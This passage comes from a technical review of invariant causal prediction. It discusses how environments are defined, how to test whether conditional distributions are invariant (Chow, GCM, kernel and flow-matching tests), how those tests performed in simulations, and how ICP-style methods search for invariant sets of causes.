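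Merging also reduces the effect of a single unusual hospital. If its slope differs by 0.5 from the slope shared by four others with the same size and spread of inputs, the slope for all five merged differs from that shared slope by only 0.1.

The analyst has to choose the groups without looking at the estimated slopes, for instance by region or type of equipment. Peters and colleagues also allow several groupings if the significance level is adjusted for the number tried. Someone who keeps merging groups until the test stops rejecting will always reach that point, because a single group has nothing to be compared with.

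### Splitting a dataset

An analyst with only one dataset can split it to create environments. If Y does not influence the variable used for the split, the test keeps its level, because Y is independent of that variable given Y's direct causes. Peters and colleagues expect the test to have more power if the variable is not a direct cause of Y, but they do not establish which causes such a split can identify.

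Splitting on Y or one of its effects breaks this guarantee. The table shows the regression of Y on the true cause X1 when the patients in environment A are split in two at zero on different variables:

| Split on | Slopes in the two halves | Constants in the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| exposure X1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| lung damage Y | 0.53 and 0.53 | −0.83 and 0.83 |
| instrument reading X2 | 0.73 and 0.73 | −0.58 and 0.58 |

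In the last two rows, a modest sample would be enough for a test to reject the true cause, even though all the patients come from the same environment.

An analyst can split the data on the outcome Y without meaning to. If patients with severe lung damage are referred to a university hospital, the hospital a patient attends is an effect of Y, so comparing hospitals amounts to splitting on Y. Before treating hospitals as environments, the analyst should find out how patients came to be in each one.

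### Inferring environments from the data

Some methods try to find the environments automatically. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) starts from a reference model, divides the data so that this model violates invariance as strongly as possible, and trains an invariant model on the resulting groups. This works well if the reference model relies only on unstable features, because the groups then differ in how strongly those features correlate with the label. If the reference model uses both stable and unstable features, success is no longer guaranteed, although the method still helped on the waterbird photographs.

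Such a division uses the outcome, so it has the same defect as splitting on Y. Suppose the reference model for environment A is the correct one, "Y equals X1". A patient goes in the first group if the exposure and the model's error have the same sign, and in the second group otherwise. The slope of Y on X1 is then 1.64 in the first group and 0.36 in the second. The search for violations has made the true cause look unstable, even though all the data come from a single environment. Groups found this way may be useful for training, but testing for invariance across them is meaningless.

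No algorithm can recover the environments from pooled data alone in every case. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves this for graph classification. To illustrate the argument with pictures, suppose that in the pooled data the label agrees with an object's shape 80% of the time, and with its colour equally often. The agreement with shape may be 80% in both environments while the agreement with colour is 70% in one and 90% in the other, or the roles of shape and colour may be swapped. If both cases produce the same pooled data, any algorithm must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. In the paper's experiments, two methods that infer environments for graphs failed to find the right ones and did worse than pooled training.

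Additional information can resolve the ambiguity. *ZIN* (2022) divides the data according to auxiliary variables and chooses the division with the largest invariance penalty. It gives conditions on these variables under which the method finds the invariant features, and shows that the method fails when the conditions do not hold. The 2023 paper on graphs argues that suitable variables are often unavailable, and that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions.

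The rule for splitting still applies to testing, so the auxiliary variables must be ones that Y does not influence, such as a patient's date of birth. As with a search for a break date, the test also keeps its level if the analyst chooses the division using one half of the patients and tests on the other half.

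## Testing whole conditional distributions with flexible models

The Chow and Wald tests compare coefficients from linear regressions. ICP's full hypothesis is that once the inputs X are known, the environment label E adds no information about the outcome Y (written Y ⊥ E | X). This hypothesis is broader and allows the relation between X and Y to have any shape.

A linear test can give a badly wrong answer when the true relation is curved. Heinze-Deml and colleagues constructed a case in which environments shift the mean of X1:

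Y = X1 + 0.5X1² + noise

X2 = Y − X1 + 0.5X1² + noise

Suppose Y = X1 + 0.5X1² + noise and X2 = Y − X1 + 0.5X1² + noise, where both noises have the same variance. Then X1 + 0.5X1² and X2 + X1 − 0.5X1² are equally reliable estimates of Y. The best prediction is their average, X1 + 0.5X2, because the squared terms cancel. A linear regression on both inputs therefore gives the best prediction in every environment, while a linear regression on X1 alone misses the curve by different amounts in different environments. With enough data, linear ICP accepts only {X1, X2} and wrongly reports X2, an effect of Y, as a cause. A test with a flexible model would also accept {X1}, so the only variable in both accepted sets would be X1, the true cause.

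### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if the inputs are continuous, a test that holds its level for every distribution satisfying conditional independence has no power against any distribution that violates it. Such a test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time, however large the violation and the sample. The result also covers testing whether two conditional distributions are equal, which is what an invariance test does when there are two environments.

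The proof works by hiding information in distant digits. Suppose that lung damage at a given exposure differs between two hospitals. Suppose we then change the tenth decimal of every recorded exposure to 1 for patients of the first hospital and to 2 for patients of the second. Exposure now determines the hospital, so the hospital label adds no information, and the hypothesis that lung damage is independent of hospital given exposure is true. But no record has changed by more than a billionth, so a test that rejects on the original data will almost always reject on the altered data too. A test that rejects the altered data at most 5% of the time therefore can't reject the original data much more often. If a test inspects the tenth decimal, the same argument works with a later one.

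More data does not remove the problem. A test's false positive rate may approach 5% for each particular distribution as the sample grows, but at any sample size there are other distributions for which the rate is still far from 5%.

There are two exceptions. If the inputs take only a few values, such as sex and blood group, the analyst can compare the environments separately within each combination. This becomes impractical with 20 yes-or-no inputs, which have over a million combinations. A valid test also exists if the analyst knows the probability of each environment given the inputs, as in a randomised trial.

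For everyone else, a test has to exclude distributions like the one with the hidden digit. It usually does so by assuming that the outcome changes smoothly with the inputs, so that a regression can learn from similar patients. The Chow test makes the much stronger assumption that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs. Shah and Peters conclude that users should choose a test based on which regression method they trust on their data, since this is easier to judge than the shape of an entire joint distribution.

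### Tests based on one pooled model

Heinze-Deml and colleagues adapted six kinds of test to this problem and published them as an R package, CondIndTests. The invariant residual distribution test is ICP's Method II with a flexible model in place of the linear regression. Either a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the entire distributions of the residuals, or a Wilcoxon test compares their location and Levene's test compares their spread.

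Opposite slopes can cancel in this test, as they do in the linear version. The test can also reject a true hypothesis if the noise depends on the inputs. Suppose Y = X1 + X1·N(0,1), so that patients with higher exposure have more variable damage. Exposures vary more in environment B than in A, so the residuals have variance 4 in B and 1 in A. The test then rejects the true cause, X1, even though the distribution of Y given X1 is the same in both environments.

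Comparing quantiles avoids this false alarm:

1. Fit a model of a conditional quantile of Y to the pooled data, such as the value that 90% of outcomes stay below at each level of the inputs.
2. Count how many outcomes exceed this value in each environment.
3. Use Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions, to check whether the share of exceedances depends on the environment.
4. Repeat for other quantiles, such as the 10th and 50th percentiles, and correct for the number of tests.

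In the example with exposure-dependent noise, about 10% of outcomes exceed the 90th percentile in both A and B, as they should. If the noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another with the same inputs, 6% of outcomes exceed the pooled 90th percentile in the first and 14% in the second, a difference that a comparison at the median would not detect.

This test misses differences between environments when exceedances balance out over the range of the inputs. For example, one environment may be noisier at low exposure and the other at high exposure, with the same overall share of exceedances in both. The test also misses opposite slopes if the inputs are symmetric around zero, because one environment has its excess at positive inputs and the other has an equal excess at negative ones.

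The residual prediction test can detect opposite slopes. It expands the inputs into many nonlinear features, regresses Y on them, and trains a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the residuals from the inputs and the environment. A second forest predicts the absolute size of the residuals, in case only their spread differs between environments. The analyst estimates how much accuracy arises by chance by simulating pure noise and processing it in the same way, about 250 times. The simulation assumes that the noise follows a known distribution, usually the normal, and does not depend on the inputs. If the nonlinear features fit the curve badly, the forest can predict the residuals from the inputs alone, and the test rejects invariance even though the environments do not differ.

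### Tests based on predictive gain

Another approach is to test whether the environment label improves the prediction of Y. The analyst trains one model on the inputs and another on the inputs plus the environment label, using two thirds of the data, and compares their errors on the remaining third. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give the first model a shuffled copy of the environment label, because a random forest can behave differently just because it has an extra input.

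In the running example, the best prediction of damage from the reading X2 has a mean squared error of about 0.774 without the environment and 0.750 with it. The improvement is small even though the slopes differ by a quarter. If only the noise variance differs, the best prediction is the same in both environments, so including the environment does not reduce the error. The test therefore does not check the full hypothesis.

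One can also predict the environment instead of Y, once from the inputs alone and once from the inputs and Y. If Y improves the prediction, the hypothesis is false. In principle, this can detect any kind of change, but comparing the shares of correct guesses discards much of the information. In the running example, the best possible classifier identifies A or B correctly for 58.3% of patients from X2 and for 60.9% from X2 and Y. Detecting this gap with 80% power takes about 4,400 test cases if a chi-squared test treats the two shares as independent. If a third of the data is held out for testing, this requires about 6,600 patients per environment, compared with about 100 for a direct comparison of slopes. The test also loses power when the inputs identify the environment almost perfectly, because Y can then improve the prediction only slightly.

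### The generalised covariance measure and kernel tests

Shah and Peters propose a simpler statistic, the generalised covariance measure (GCM). For two environments coded 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Regress Y on the inputs with any suitable method, and keep the residuals.
2. Regress the environment label on the inputs, and keep those residuals too.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each patient, and call the product R.
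4. Compute T = √n × (mean of R) ÷ (standard deviation of R), and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

If Y is independent of the environment given the inputs, R has mean zero. The method is appealing because the errors in the two regressions multiply. If each has a typical error of 0.05, the bias in the mean of R is at most 0.0025. The test holds its level in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions are met. The product shrinks fast enough if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which many methods achieve for smooth functions of a few inputs.

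The GCM cannot detect a difference that averages to zero over the inputs. In the running example, the mean of Y given X2 differs between A and B by 0.167 times X2. This difference is positive for half the patients and negative for the other half, so R has mean zero and the test cannot detect the difference at any sample size. Testing the product of Y and X2 as well solves this problem, because the difference is then 0.167 times X2², which is never negative. Shah and Peters allow any number of such transformations, provided the analyst fixes them in advance, and base the test on the largest resulting statistic.

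Kernel conditional independence tests look for any form of dependence between Y and the environment given the inputs. They represent Y and the environment by many nonlinear functions, remove what a regression on the inputs can predict, and measure whether the remainders are related. If the regression smooths too much, part of the inputs' effect stays in both remainders and is mistaken for a direct link between Y and the environment.

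An older kernel test has the same weakness. It sorts patients into clusters with similar inputs and shuffles the labels within each cluster to estimate what differences would arise by chance. Suppose one cluster contains exposures from 1 to 2, with an average of 1.4 among A's patients and 1.6 among B's. With a slope of 1, average damage differs by 0.2 between the two groups even though the relation is identical, so the test will reject invariance in a large enough sample.

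### How the tests performed in simulations

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared these tests, except the GCM, in 27,478 simulations with six variables and between 100 and 5,000 observations. They ran ICP with each test and recorded how often ICP reported a variable that was not a cause. This rate was at or below about 5% for every test.

This is weaker evidence of correct size than it seems. Even if a test wrongly rejects the true set of causes, ICP may not report a false cause, because it reports nothing when it also rejects every other set or when it accepts the empty set. The paper acknowledges that the tests may have rejected the true set more than 5% of the time.

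Power was measured as the number of variables that were both reported and true causes, divided by the number that were either. The average score was about 0.4, but random guessing did not do much worse, because two of the six variables have no causes and reporting none for them scores 1. The best tests scored about a third for a variable with one cause and about a tenth for a variable with three.

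For the variable with a single cause, power fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000. Heinze-Deml and colleagues attribute this to bias in the fitted models. A flexible model is always slightly wrong, and when the environments have different inputs, its errors differ between them. Suppose this makes the mean residuals of two equally large environments differ by 0.06 when the noise has variance 1. A 5% test for equal means then rejects a true hypothesis of invariance in 7% of samples with 200 observations in total, 27% with 2,000 and 56% with 5,000. The bias normally shrinks as the sample grows, but to keep the error rate near 5% it must shrink faster than the standard error, which may not happen for a smooth fit in several inputs.

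The most consistent method in the simulations was the residual distribution test with Wilcoxon and Levene's tests and a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per input. But this test requires noise that does not depend on the inputs, and the simulations met that requirement. For environments described by a continuous variable, such as temperature, the paper suggests the residual prediction test. If the relation may well be linear, it recommends starting with linear ICP, which has more power, and turning to a flexible version if linear ICP rejects every set. The analyst then has to correct for having tried two methods.

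### Overlap

Flexible tests depend heavily on overlap between environments because, as Patel points out, invariance is meaningful only for inputs that occur in all of them. But environments with identical inputs provide little information, because many wrong sets of variables are then invariant too.

In the running example, a stronger intervention on exposure makes the slopes differ more but leaves less overlap between the environments. The slope on X2 is 0.667 in A and 0.833 in B, where exposure has variance 4, and about 84% of B's X2 readings lie within two standard deviations of A's mean. If exposure in B had variance 100, the slope there would be 0.990, about twice as far from A's slope, but only 27% of B's readings would lie in that range. A linear test would benefit from the stronger intervention because it assumes that A's line continues beyond A's data. But with a flexible model,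 A's data give no basis for predicting what happens in A at a reading of 15, which is far outside their range.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. Take two environments with independent, normally distributed inputs, and shift the mean of some of them by two standard deviations. Overlap can be measured by the area that the two densities share, which is 100% for identical distributions:

| Inputs shifted | Shared area |
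|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 9 | 0.3% |

With nine shifted inputs, each one still looks comparable on its own, so separate histograms would not reveal the lack of overlap between environments. A classifier trained to predict the environment from all the inputs works better. Patients whom it assigns to one environment with probability near 1 have no counterparts in the others. An analyst can exclude them without invalidating the test, because the exclusion depends only on the inputs, but the conclusion then applies only to the patients who remain.

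### Patel's comparison of test designs

Patel measured how much the design of a test matters when interventions are strong. The simulated data had ten input variables, five environments and 2,000 observations, and interventions shifted the means of variables by 2. Y depended on a weighted sum z of its causes either linearly, through the unbounded curve z + ½ sin 2z, or through tanh z + ½ sin 2z, a curve that flattens out. At a nominal level of 5%, Patel estimated size by testing the true causes in 150 samples per curve, and power by testing wrong sets in 100 samples.

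| Design | Size, linear | Size, unbounded curve | Size, flattening curve | Power, a cause missing | Power, an effect added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, patients grouped by predicted outcome | 49.3% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 98% | 81% |
| GCM | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Rich model, no grouping | 6.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 100% | 86% |
| Rich model, patients grouped by inputs | 6.7% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 100% | 28% |
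| The same, with a linear adjustment in each group | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 100% | 16% |

The first design compares residuals among patients with the same predicted outcome. These patients can have very different inputs, and the model's errors then differ between environments. The rich model reduces these errors by combining a linear term with smooth functions at several scales, which was enough for two of the three curves. Grouping patients by their inputs also helped with the flattening curve, because the test then shuffles environment labels only among similar patients.

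The GCM rejected invariance almost every time, even when it held, so its 100% power doesn't show that it can detect violations. Patel attributes the false rejections to poor overlap, because strong interventions make the environment almost predictable from the inputs, which makes the regression for the environment label unreliable. However, reducing the penalty on large coefficients in that regression from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ lowered the size (the false rejection rate) from 100% to 13.3%. Most of the excess false rejections therefore seem to have come from too much smoothing, which a user can correct.

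The differences in size between the last two designs are too small to interpret, because with 150 samples, a test with a true size of 5% will often have an observed size anywhere from 2% to 8%. The loss of power is much clearer. Grouping by inputs reduced the chance of detecting an added effect from 86% to 28%, because little variation in Y remains once all its causes are in the model, and grouping leaves fewer comparisons that can reveal a difference.

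Patel prefers the grouped design without the adjustment because users cannot know the shape of the curve in advance and because a search that starts with the smallest sets reaches the true causes before any larger set. This choice is reasonable for finding causes, but it doesn't help someone checking a finished model that may include an effect of Y, since the design would pass such a model 72% of the time.

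The study covers one sample size, one intervention strength and only synthetic data. Patel also tried real data, but the tests lost their calibration because of how the benchmark was built. Users can check the test's calibration on their own inputs by fitting the pooled model, simulating new outcomes from it so that invariance holds by construction, and counting how often the test rejects. This reveals problems caused by poor overlap, though only for curves like the fitted one.

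### A test based on flow matching

*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) uses flow matching to compare whole conditional distributions in two groups. Flow matching trains a generative model to move random noise step by step until it has the distribution of the data. For an outcome Y and a random noise value Z, it forms the mixture (1 − t)Z + tY at a random time t between 0 and 1, then trains the model to predict the direction of movement, Y − Z, from the time, the mixture and the inputs. Under regularity conditions, these directions are the same in two groups exactly when the conditional distributions are.

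The test then resembles the GCM. One neural network predicts the direction of movement from the pooled data, and another predicts the group from the same information. The test multiplies their residuals and uses a kernel to check whether the product averages zero everywhere, so positive and negative differences can't cancel. It evaluates the networks on held-out data. Like the GCM, it requires the product of the two prediction errors to shrink fast enough, and it assumes that the groups' inputs overlap.

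Zhu and Zhao simulated 2,000 observations per group and compared the test with earlier ones. One of these generates artificial outcomes with a diffusion model, and another compares ranks weighted by estimated density ratios. The table shows how often each rejected at the 5% level with a single outcome variable:

| Inputs | Difference between groups | Flow matching | Diffusion model | Weighted ranks |
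|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 5 | mean shifted by 0.2 | 64.8% | 12.0% | 45.2% |
| 100 | mean shifted by 0.2 | 62.4% | 3.2% | 32.2% |
| 5 | noise doubled | 100% | 55.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 | none, in the noise simulation | 6.4% | 6.8% | 47.4% |
| 100 | noise doubled | 58.4% | 50.8% | 48.0% |

The flow matching test did best in these cases, and its false positive rate stayed between 5.2% and 6.4% in all the simulations. With three outcome variables and 100 inputs, however, it detected doubled noise only 56.6% of the time, while the diffusion test detected it every time.

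Power probably drops with 100 inputs because the groups overlap less. In the noise simulation, every input differs by 0.4 between the groups, so the overlap falls from 65% with five inputs to 5% with 100. In the simulation with shifted means, only four inputs differ, and power hardly changes.

Flexibility also reduces power in these simulations. The true relation is linear, and an ordinary regression with a term for the group would detect the mean shift of 0.2 about 99% of the time. If the regression line were known, fewer than 20 observations per group would be enough to detect doubled noise with 80% power.

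Zhu and Zhao also applied the test to 1,054 HIV patients from the ACTG 175 trial, who had been randomly assigned to one drug or a combination of two. The test rejected the hypothesis that immune-cell counts after about 20 weeks had the same distribution in both groups, given age, weight and initial counts (p = 0.002). Here the environment is the treatment, which acts directly on the outcome, so the rejection shows a treatment effect. Because treatment was random, shuffling the treatment labels would have given an exact test even if the neural networks were inaccurate.

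### Tests for yes-or-no outcomes

If Y is either 0 or 1, its conditional mean determines its whole conditional distribution, so testing for equal conditional means is enough to test the full hypothesis. The variance of the residuals necessarily depends on the inputs, so comparing it between environments is misleading.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, adapt four tests to this case. Their paper concerns people who change their inputs in response to a prediction model, such as drivers who want a lower insurance premium. One test compares only the mean residual between environments, so it can still miss differences that cancel out. Another, TRAM-GCM, applies the GCM to classifiers. A third checks whether the environment helps a classifier rank cases by risk. The last predicts the environment with and without Y and compares the predicted probabilities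 case by case, which uses more information than counting correct predictions.

TRAM-GCM was tested on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and three pairs of light sensors. The outcome was whether the first infrared sensor exceeded a threshold. In two of the three training environments, the experimenters made the conditions at the third pair of sensors depend on this outcome, to a different degree in each. Each environment had 10,000 observations, and the seven inputs gave 128 possible subsets.

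Only one set, the three light settings and the second pair of sensors, passed both the invariance test and a second screen for accuracy. It correctly excluded the third pair. The second pair improved the predictions, although a causal graph based on the device's published documentation would have suggested using the light settings alone. Further tests showed that the sensors were still related to one another given those settings, perhaps because of background light.

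## Searching for sets of variables that give an invariant model

An analyst who doesn't know which inputs to use can test every possible set of them. ICP turns the results into a list of causes with a known error rate. Other methods using the same data often find more causes, but they don't control that error rate.

### The ICP algorithm and its guarantee

ICP has three steps:

1. Test every set of inputs for invariance at the 5% level, including the empty set.
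2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that belong to all of these sets. If the test rejects every set, report nothing.

The running example has two inputs, exposure X1 and the instrument reading X2, so there are four sets to test. With ample data from environments A and B, the results are:

| Inputs | Difference between A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | Y has variance 2 in A and 5 in B | rejected |
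| X1 | none | accepted |
| X2 | slope of 0.667 in A and 0.833 in B | rejected |
| X1 and X2 | none | accepted |

The accepted sets are {X1} and {X1, X2}. ICP returns X1, the only variable in both. The set {X1, X2} passes even though it fails once the instrument ages, but ICP still leaves out X2 because {X1} also passes.

The proof that Peters and colleagues give for the error rate takes three lines:

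1. The true set of causes is invariant, so a valid 5% test accepts it with probability at least 95%.
2. If the test accepts the true set, every reported variable is a true cause, because reported variables belong to all accepted sets.
3. So ICP reports a false cause with probability at most 5%.

With 20 inputs, ICP runs more than a million tests, but its guarantee needs no correction for the number of tests because it depends only on the test of the true set. If that set passes, errors on other sets cannot add a false cause to the list.

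An analyst who repeats the search for many outcomes needs a correction for multiple testing, because each outcome has its own true set of variables. In a study of yeast genes, Peters and colleagues divided an overall significance level of 1% by 1,479, the number of genes deleted in the experiments.

ICP also gives a range for each causal slope. It computes a confidence interval from the pooled data for every accepted set and takes the union of these intervals. With 5% tests and 95% intervals, the resulting ranges cover the true slopes with probability at least 90%. In the running example, the slope on X1 is close to 1 in the regression on X1 alone and close to 0.5 in the regression on both inputs. ICP therefore establishes that exposure is a cause but does not determine which of the two slopes is causal.

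### When the test rejects the true causes

If a nominal 5% test rejects the true set 20% of the time, ICP guarantees only an 80% chance of reporting no false cause. In the running example, if the test rejects {X1} but accepts {X1, X2}, ICP reports X2 as a cause.

Linear ICP can also make the milder error of reporting an indirect cause instead of the direct ones. Heinze-Deml and colleagues describe an outcome that depends on the difference between the squares of its two direct causes. A third variable influences both causes in a way that makes the outcome a linear function of that variable plus noise. Linear ICP rejects the two direct causes, because a linear function of them fits the outcome badly, and reports the third variable.

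A wrong assumption often leads ICP to reject every set of variables and report nothing, as in the IRM paper's example of unequal noise. But at a significance level as strict as the yeast study's, even a set that fits badly will usually pass, so Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set had a p-value above 10%.

They also suggest a remedy for environments that act on Y directly. Suppose that at most one of ten hospitals has changed its assay, but nobody knows which. The analyst can accept a set if it passes in at least one group of nine hospitals. The true set still passes at least 95% of the time, because it is invariant across any nine unchanged hospitals. Wrong sets also pass more easily, so ICP will find fewer causes.

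### The cost in missed causes

A method that never reports any variables also satisfies the guarantee. ICP can report almost nothing when its test is weak, because every wrongly accepted set can remove variables from the intersection. In the sample of a hundred patients, the Chow F test on both coefficients gave a p-value of 0.07 for {X2}. If ICP uses this test and accepts both {X1} and {X2}, it reports no variables, because the two sets have none in common.

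Peters and colleagues simulated 100 linear systems, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP reported a false cause in at most about 5% of the datasets, while each competing method did so in at least 40% of the datasets for some systems. But ICP was the best method for finding exactly the right set in only 23 systems. LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from non-normal noise, was the best in 54, although no theory justifies its use on data from interventions. The simulated data met ICP's assumptions, so its low error rate confirms the theorem but does not show how ICP behaves when those assumptions fail.

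ICP found even less in the nonlinear simulations of Heinze-Deml and colleagues, where it scored at most about 0.1 for an outcome with three causes. Their score, Jaccard similarity, measures the overlap between the reported and true causes and is 1 for a perfect match. ICP would score 0.1 if it found one of the three causes in 30% of the simulations and nothing in the rest.

One reason is that a subset of the three causes often passes the test. If no environment changes one of the causes, its influence looks like noise in Y, so a set without it is invariant too. For another outcome, a variable's effects along two paths cancelled, and the empty set often passed. ICP did better when the environments changed different variables than when they changed all the variables by different amounts.

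### Defining sets

Two inputs can be so closely related that either can stand in for the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues met this problem when they looked for causes of national fertility rates in United Nations data, with nine candidate causes and the continents as environments. At the 10% level, their test accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
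- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No variable is in all three accepted sets, so ICP identifies no causes. But every accepted set contains one of the two mortality rates, so if one of these sets is the true set of causes, at least one of the rates must be a cause.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a group a defining set. It shares at least one variable with every accepted set, but no longer does if any of its variables is removed. With probability at least 90%, every defining set contains a true cause. For the hundred patients, if the accepted sets are {X1}, {X2} and {X1, X2}, the defining set is {X1, X2}, so the analyst can still conclude that at least one of exposure and the reading is a cause.

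The fertility data have six other defining sets. Each consists of under-five mortality, either imports or urban population, and one of education spending, exports and GDP per capita. A variable's presence in a defining set is therefore weak evidence that it is a cause.

The accepted models can also predict the effect of a policy. When Heinze-Deml and colleagues varied only one of the two mortality rates, the range of predicted effects included zero, because some accepted models omit that rate. When they raised both, every model predicted higher fertility. Lowering both to European averages reduced the predicted fertility of most African countries.

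These conclusions assume that a continent affects fertility only through the nine variables. Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable because the data contain no measure of the spread of new ideas, which some demographers consider a main cause of falling fertility.

### The smallest invariant set

There can be many invariant sets, because adding variables that Y does not influence to the true set keeps it invariant. With ten such variables, 1,024 invariant sets contain all of Y's causes and none of its effects.

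Patel names the two conditions that together rule out any other invariant sets:

- *Parent activation*: no set that lacks a direct cause is invariant.
- *Descendant activation*: no set that includes an effect of Y is invariant.

The true causes are then both the smallest invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets. Parent activation alone is enough for this, because it means every invariant set contains all the causes. In A and B, for example, descendant activation fails and {X1, X2} is invariant, but {X1} is still the smallest invariant set.

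Parent activation can fail even if the environments intervene on every cause. Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes:

C2 = −C1 + noise

Y = C1 + C2 + noise

In ordinary data, C1 cancels out and Y consists only of noise. One experiment holds C1 at its average, zero, and another does the same with C2. If the noise in C1 and C2 has the same distribution, Y also has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set is then invariant, and ICP reports no causes. Holding each cause at a value other than its average would have revealed both. Patel describes another way for parent activation to fail. If the effect of the causes levels off, a large shift in one of them can push Y into the flat region, where shifts in the others no longer affect it.

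A single intervention can also be enough to identify all the causes of Y. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear systems in which all the other causes directly influence the last one. The intervention must be on that last cause, and the result holds except for special parameter values. Intervening only on effects of Y helps rule those effects out but doesn't identify any causes.

### How often the search finds the true set

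Patel compared two ways of choosing variables from the accepted sets. The smallest-set rule takes the smallest accepted set and breaks ties by prediction error. The intersection rule keeps the variables common to all accepted sets, as ICP does.

The smallest-set rule is riskier than the intersection rule because one wrong acceptance can determine the result. If the test accepts both {X1} and {X2} in the hundred patients, the smallest-set rule will normally choose X2, the effect, because it predicts damage better than exposure does. The intersection rule will select no variables, because the two sets have none in common.

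The smallest-set rule also depends on many correct decisions. In simulations with eight inputs, three of which are causes, the test has to reject all 36 sets of one or two inputs and accept the true set. If each rejection had an independent 99% chance, all 36 would occur only 70% of the time. Patel's test accepted the true set in all eight simulated systems, but rejected every smaller set in only three of them with 500 observations, six with 1,000 and seven with 2,000.

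A harder experiment had five environments and 1,000 inputs, four of which were causes. Patel first screened the inputs down to ten, then tested sets of up to four. There are 210 sets of four, and at most one of them can be the true set. With 500 observations, the test accepted an average of 25 of these 210 sets and 0.8 of the ten single variables. The smallest-set rule therefore often stopped at a wrong single variable, and the intersection was empty. With 2,000 observations, the test accepted four of the 210 sets and no single variables.

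The table shows the average Jaccard similarity over eight simulated datasets. The lasso is a regression that sets small coefficients to zero.

| Method | 250 observations | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | False causes per dataset at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-set rule | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Intersection rule | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Linear ICP | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
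| Screening alone | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Lasso on pooled data | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.00 |

Screening alone scored best with 500 or more observations because it always reported four variables, but at 2,000 observations, on average one of the four was false. Linear ICP did at least as well as both of Patel's rules at every sample size, probably because the simulated curve stays close to a straight line.

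With 1,000 observations, the intersection rule reported three false causes in total, or 0.38 per dataset. Patel explains that the guarantee no longer holds when the test rejects the true set. Screening can also break the guarantee, because it dropped about a fifth of the causes at this sample size, and a set that is missing a cause cannot be the true set.

When Patel weakened the interventions on the causes, the intersection rule's score at 2,000 observations fell from 0.41 to 0.15. It fell to 0.03 when parent activation failed, mostly because the rule reported almost nothing. Patel considers the intersection rule easier to defend when nobody knows how strongly the environments differ. This seems right for claims about causes, since an empty list is less harmful than a wrong one.

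### Penalties instead of tests

Environment invariant least squares, the method of Fan and colleagues, replaces the tests with a penalty. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

the sum over e of Rᵉ(β) + γ · the sum over e and over all j with βⱼ ≠ 0 of (Eᵉ[(Y − xᵀβ)xⱼ])².

Here Rᵉ is the mean squared error in environment e, Eᵉ is the average over that environment, and γ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if, in every environment, the errors are uncorrelated with every input the model uses. This is stricter than IRMv1, which requires only that the errors be uncorrelated with the predictions.

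Since the method also minimises prediction error, it selects large invariant sets over small ones. In A and B, the predictors (X1 + X2)/2 and X1 both have no penalty, but the first has an error of 0.5 and the second an error of 1. The method therefore includes the effect X2, whatever the value of γ. Adding environment C, where the instrument has aged, solves this problem if γ is above about 2.2, because the method then selects X1 alone.

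Fan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a large enough γ, their method keeps all the causes and drops every input correlated with the noise in Y. The main condition is that regressing Y on any set containing such an input gives different slopes in different environments. The required γ grows as the environments become more similar. For example, when classifying cows and camels, a moderate γ is enough if 90% of the animals stand on their usual background in one environment and 60% in the other. If the shares are 90% and 89%, both γ and the sample have to be much larger.

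The condition can fail in unexpected ways because the method compares only slopes. Suppose that X1 and the noise in Y each have variance 0.5, and an instrument reads 0.5Y plus noise of variance 1 in one environment and 2Y plus the same noise in the other. The slope of Y on the reading is 0.4 in both environments. The residual variances are 0.8 and 0.2, so ICP would reject the reading given enough data. But their average is 0.5, the same as the error from predicting Y with its true cause, X1, so the penalised method cannot distinguish the reading from X1.

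In simulations with two environments and 12 inputs, three of which were causes, the method selected nearly all the causes and almost no effects as the sample grew. ICP often missed the causes even with 1,000 observations per environment. In one sample with 300 observations per environment, the method kept the three causes and one irrelevant variable for any γ between 15 and 3,000. Above about 4,000, it favoured a model with only one of the causes.

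The method has no equivalent of the 5% level. Its guarantee holds when the sample and γ are large enough, but how large they must be depends on quantities the analyst doesn't know. If the main condition fails, as it does in A and B, more data only makes the method more likely to include a false cause.

### Posterior probabilities instead of tests

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, assign a probability to every set. They start from a prior probability and multiply it, for each observation, by the ratio

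(density of the outcome under the pooled model) ÷ (density under the model for its own environment).

Both models use only the inputs in the set. If the set is invariant, the two true densities are equal and the ratio is 1. Otherwise the ratios tend to be below 1, and their product shrinks as the sample grows.

For {X2} in the hundred patients, the product is about 0.05 if all the models are normal linear regressions. For an invariant set with one input, it is typically about 0.3, because separate models always fit a sample slightly better than a pooled one. If both sets have the same prior probability, {X1} is therefore typically about six times as probable as {X2}. ICP loses this information when it accepts both sets and reports nothing.

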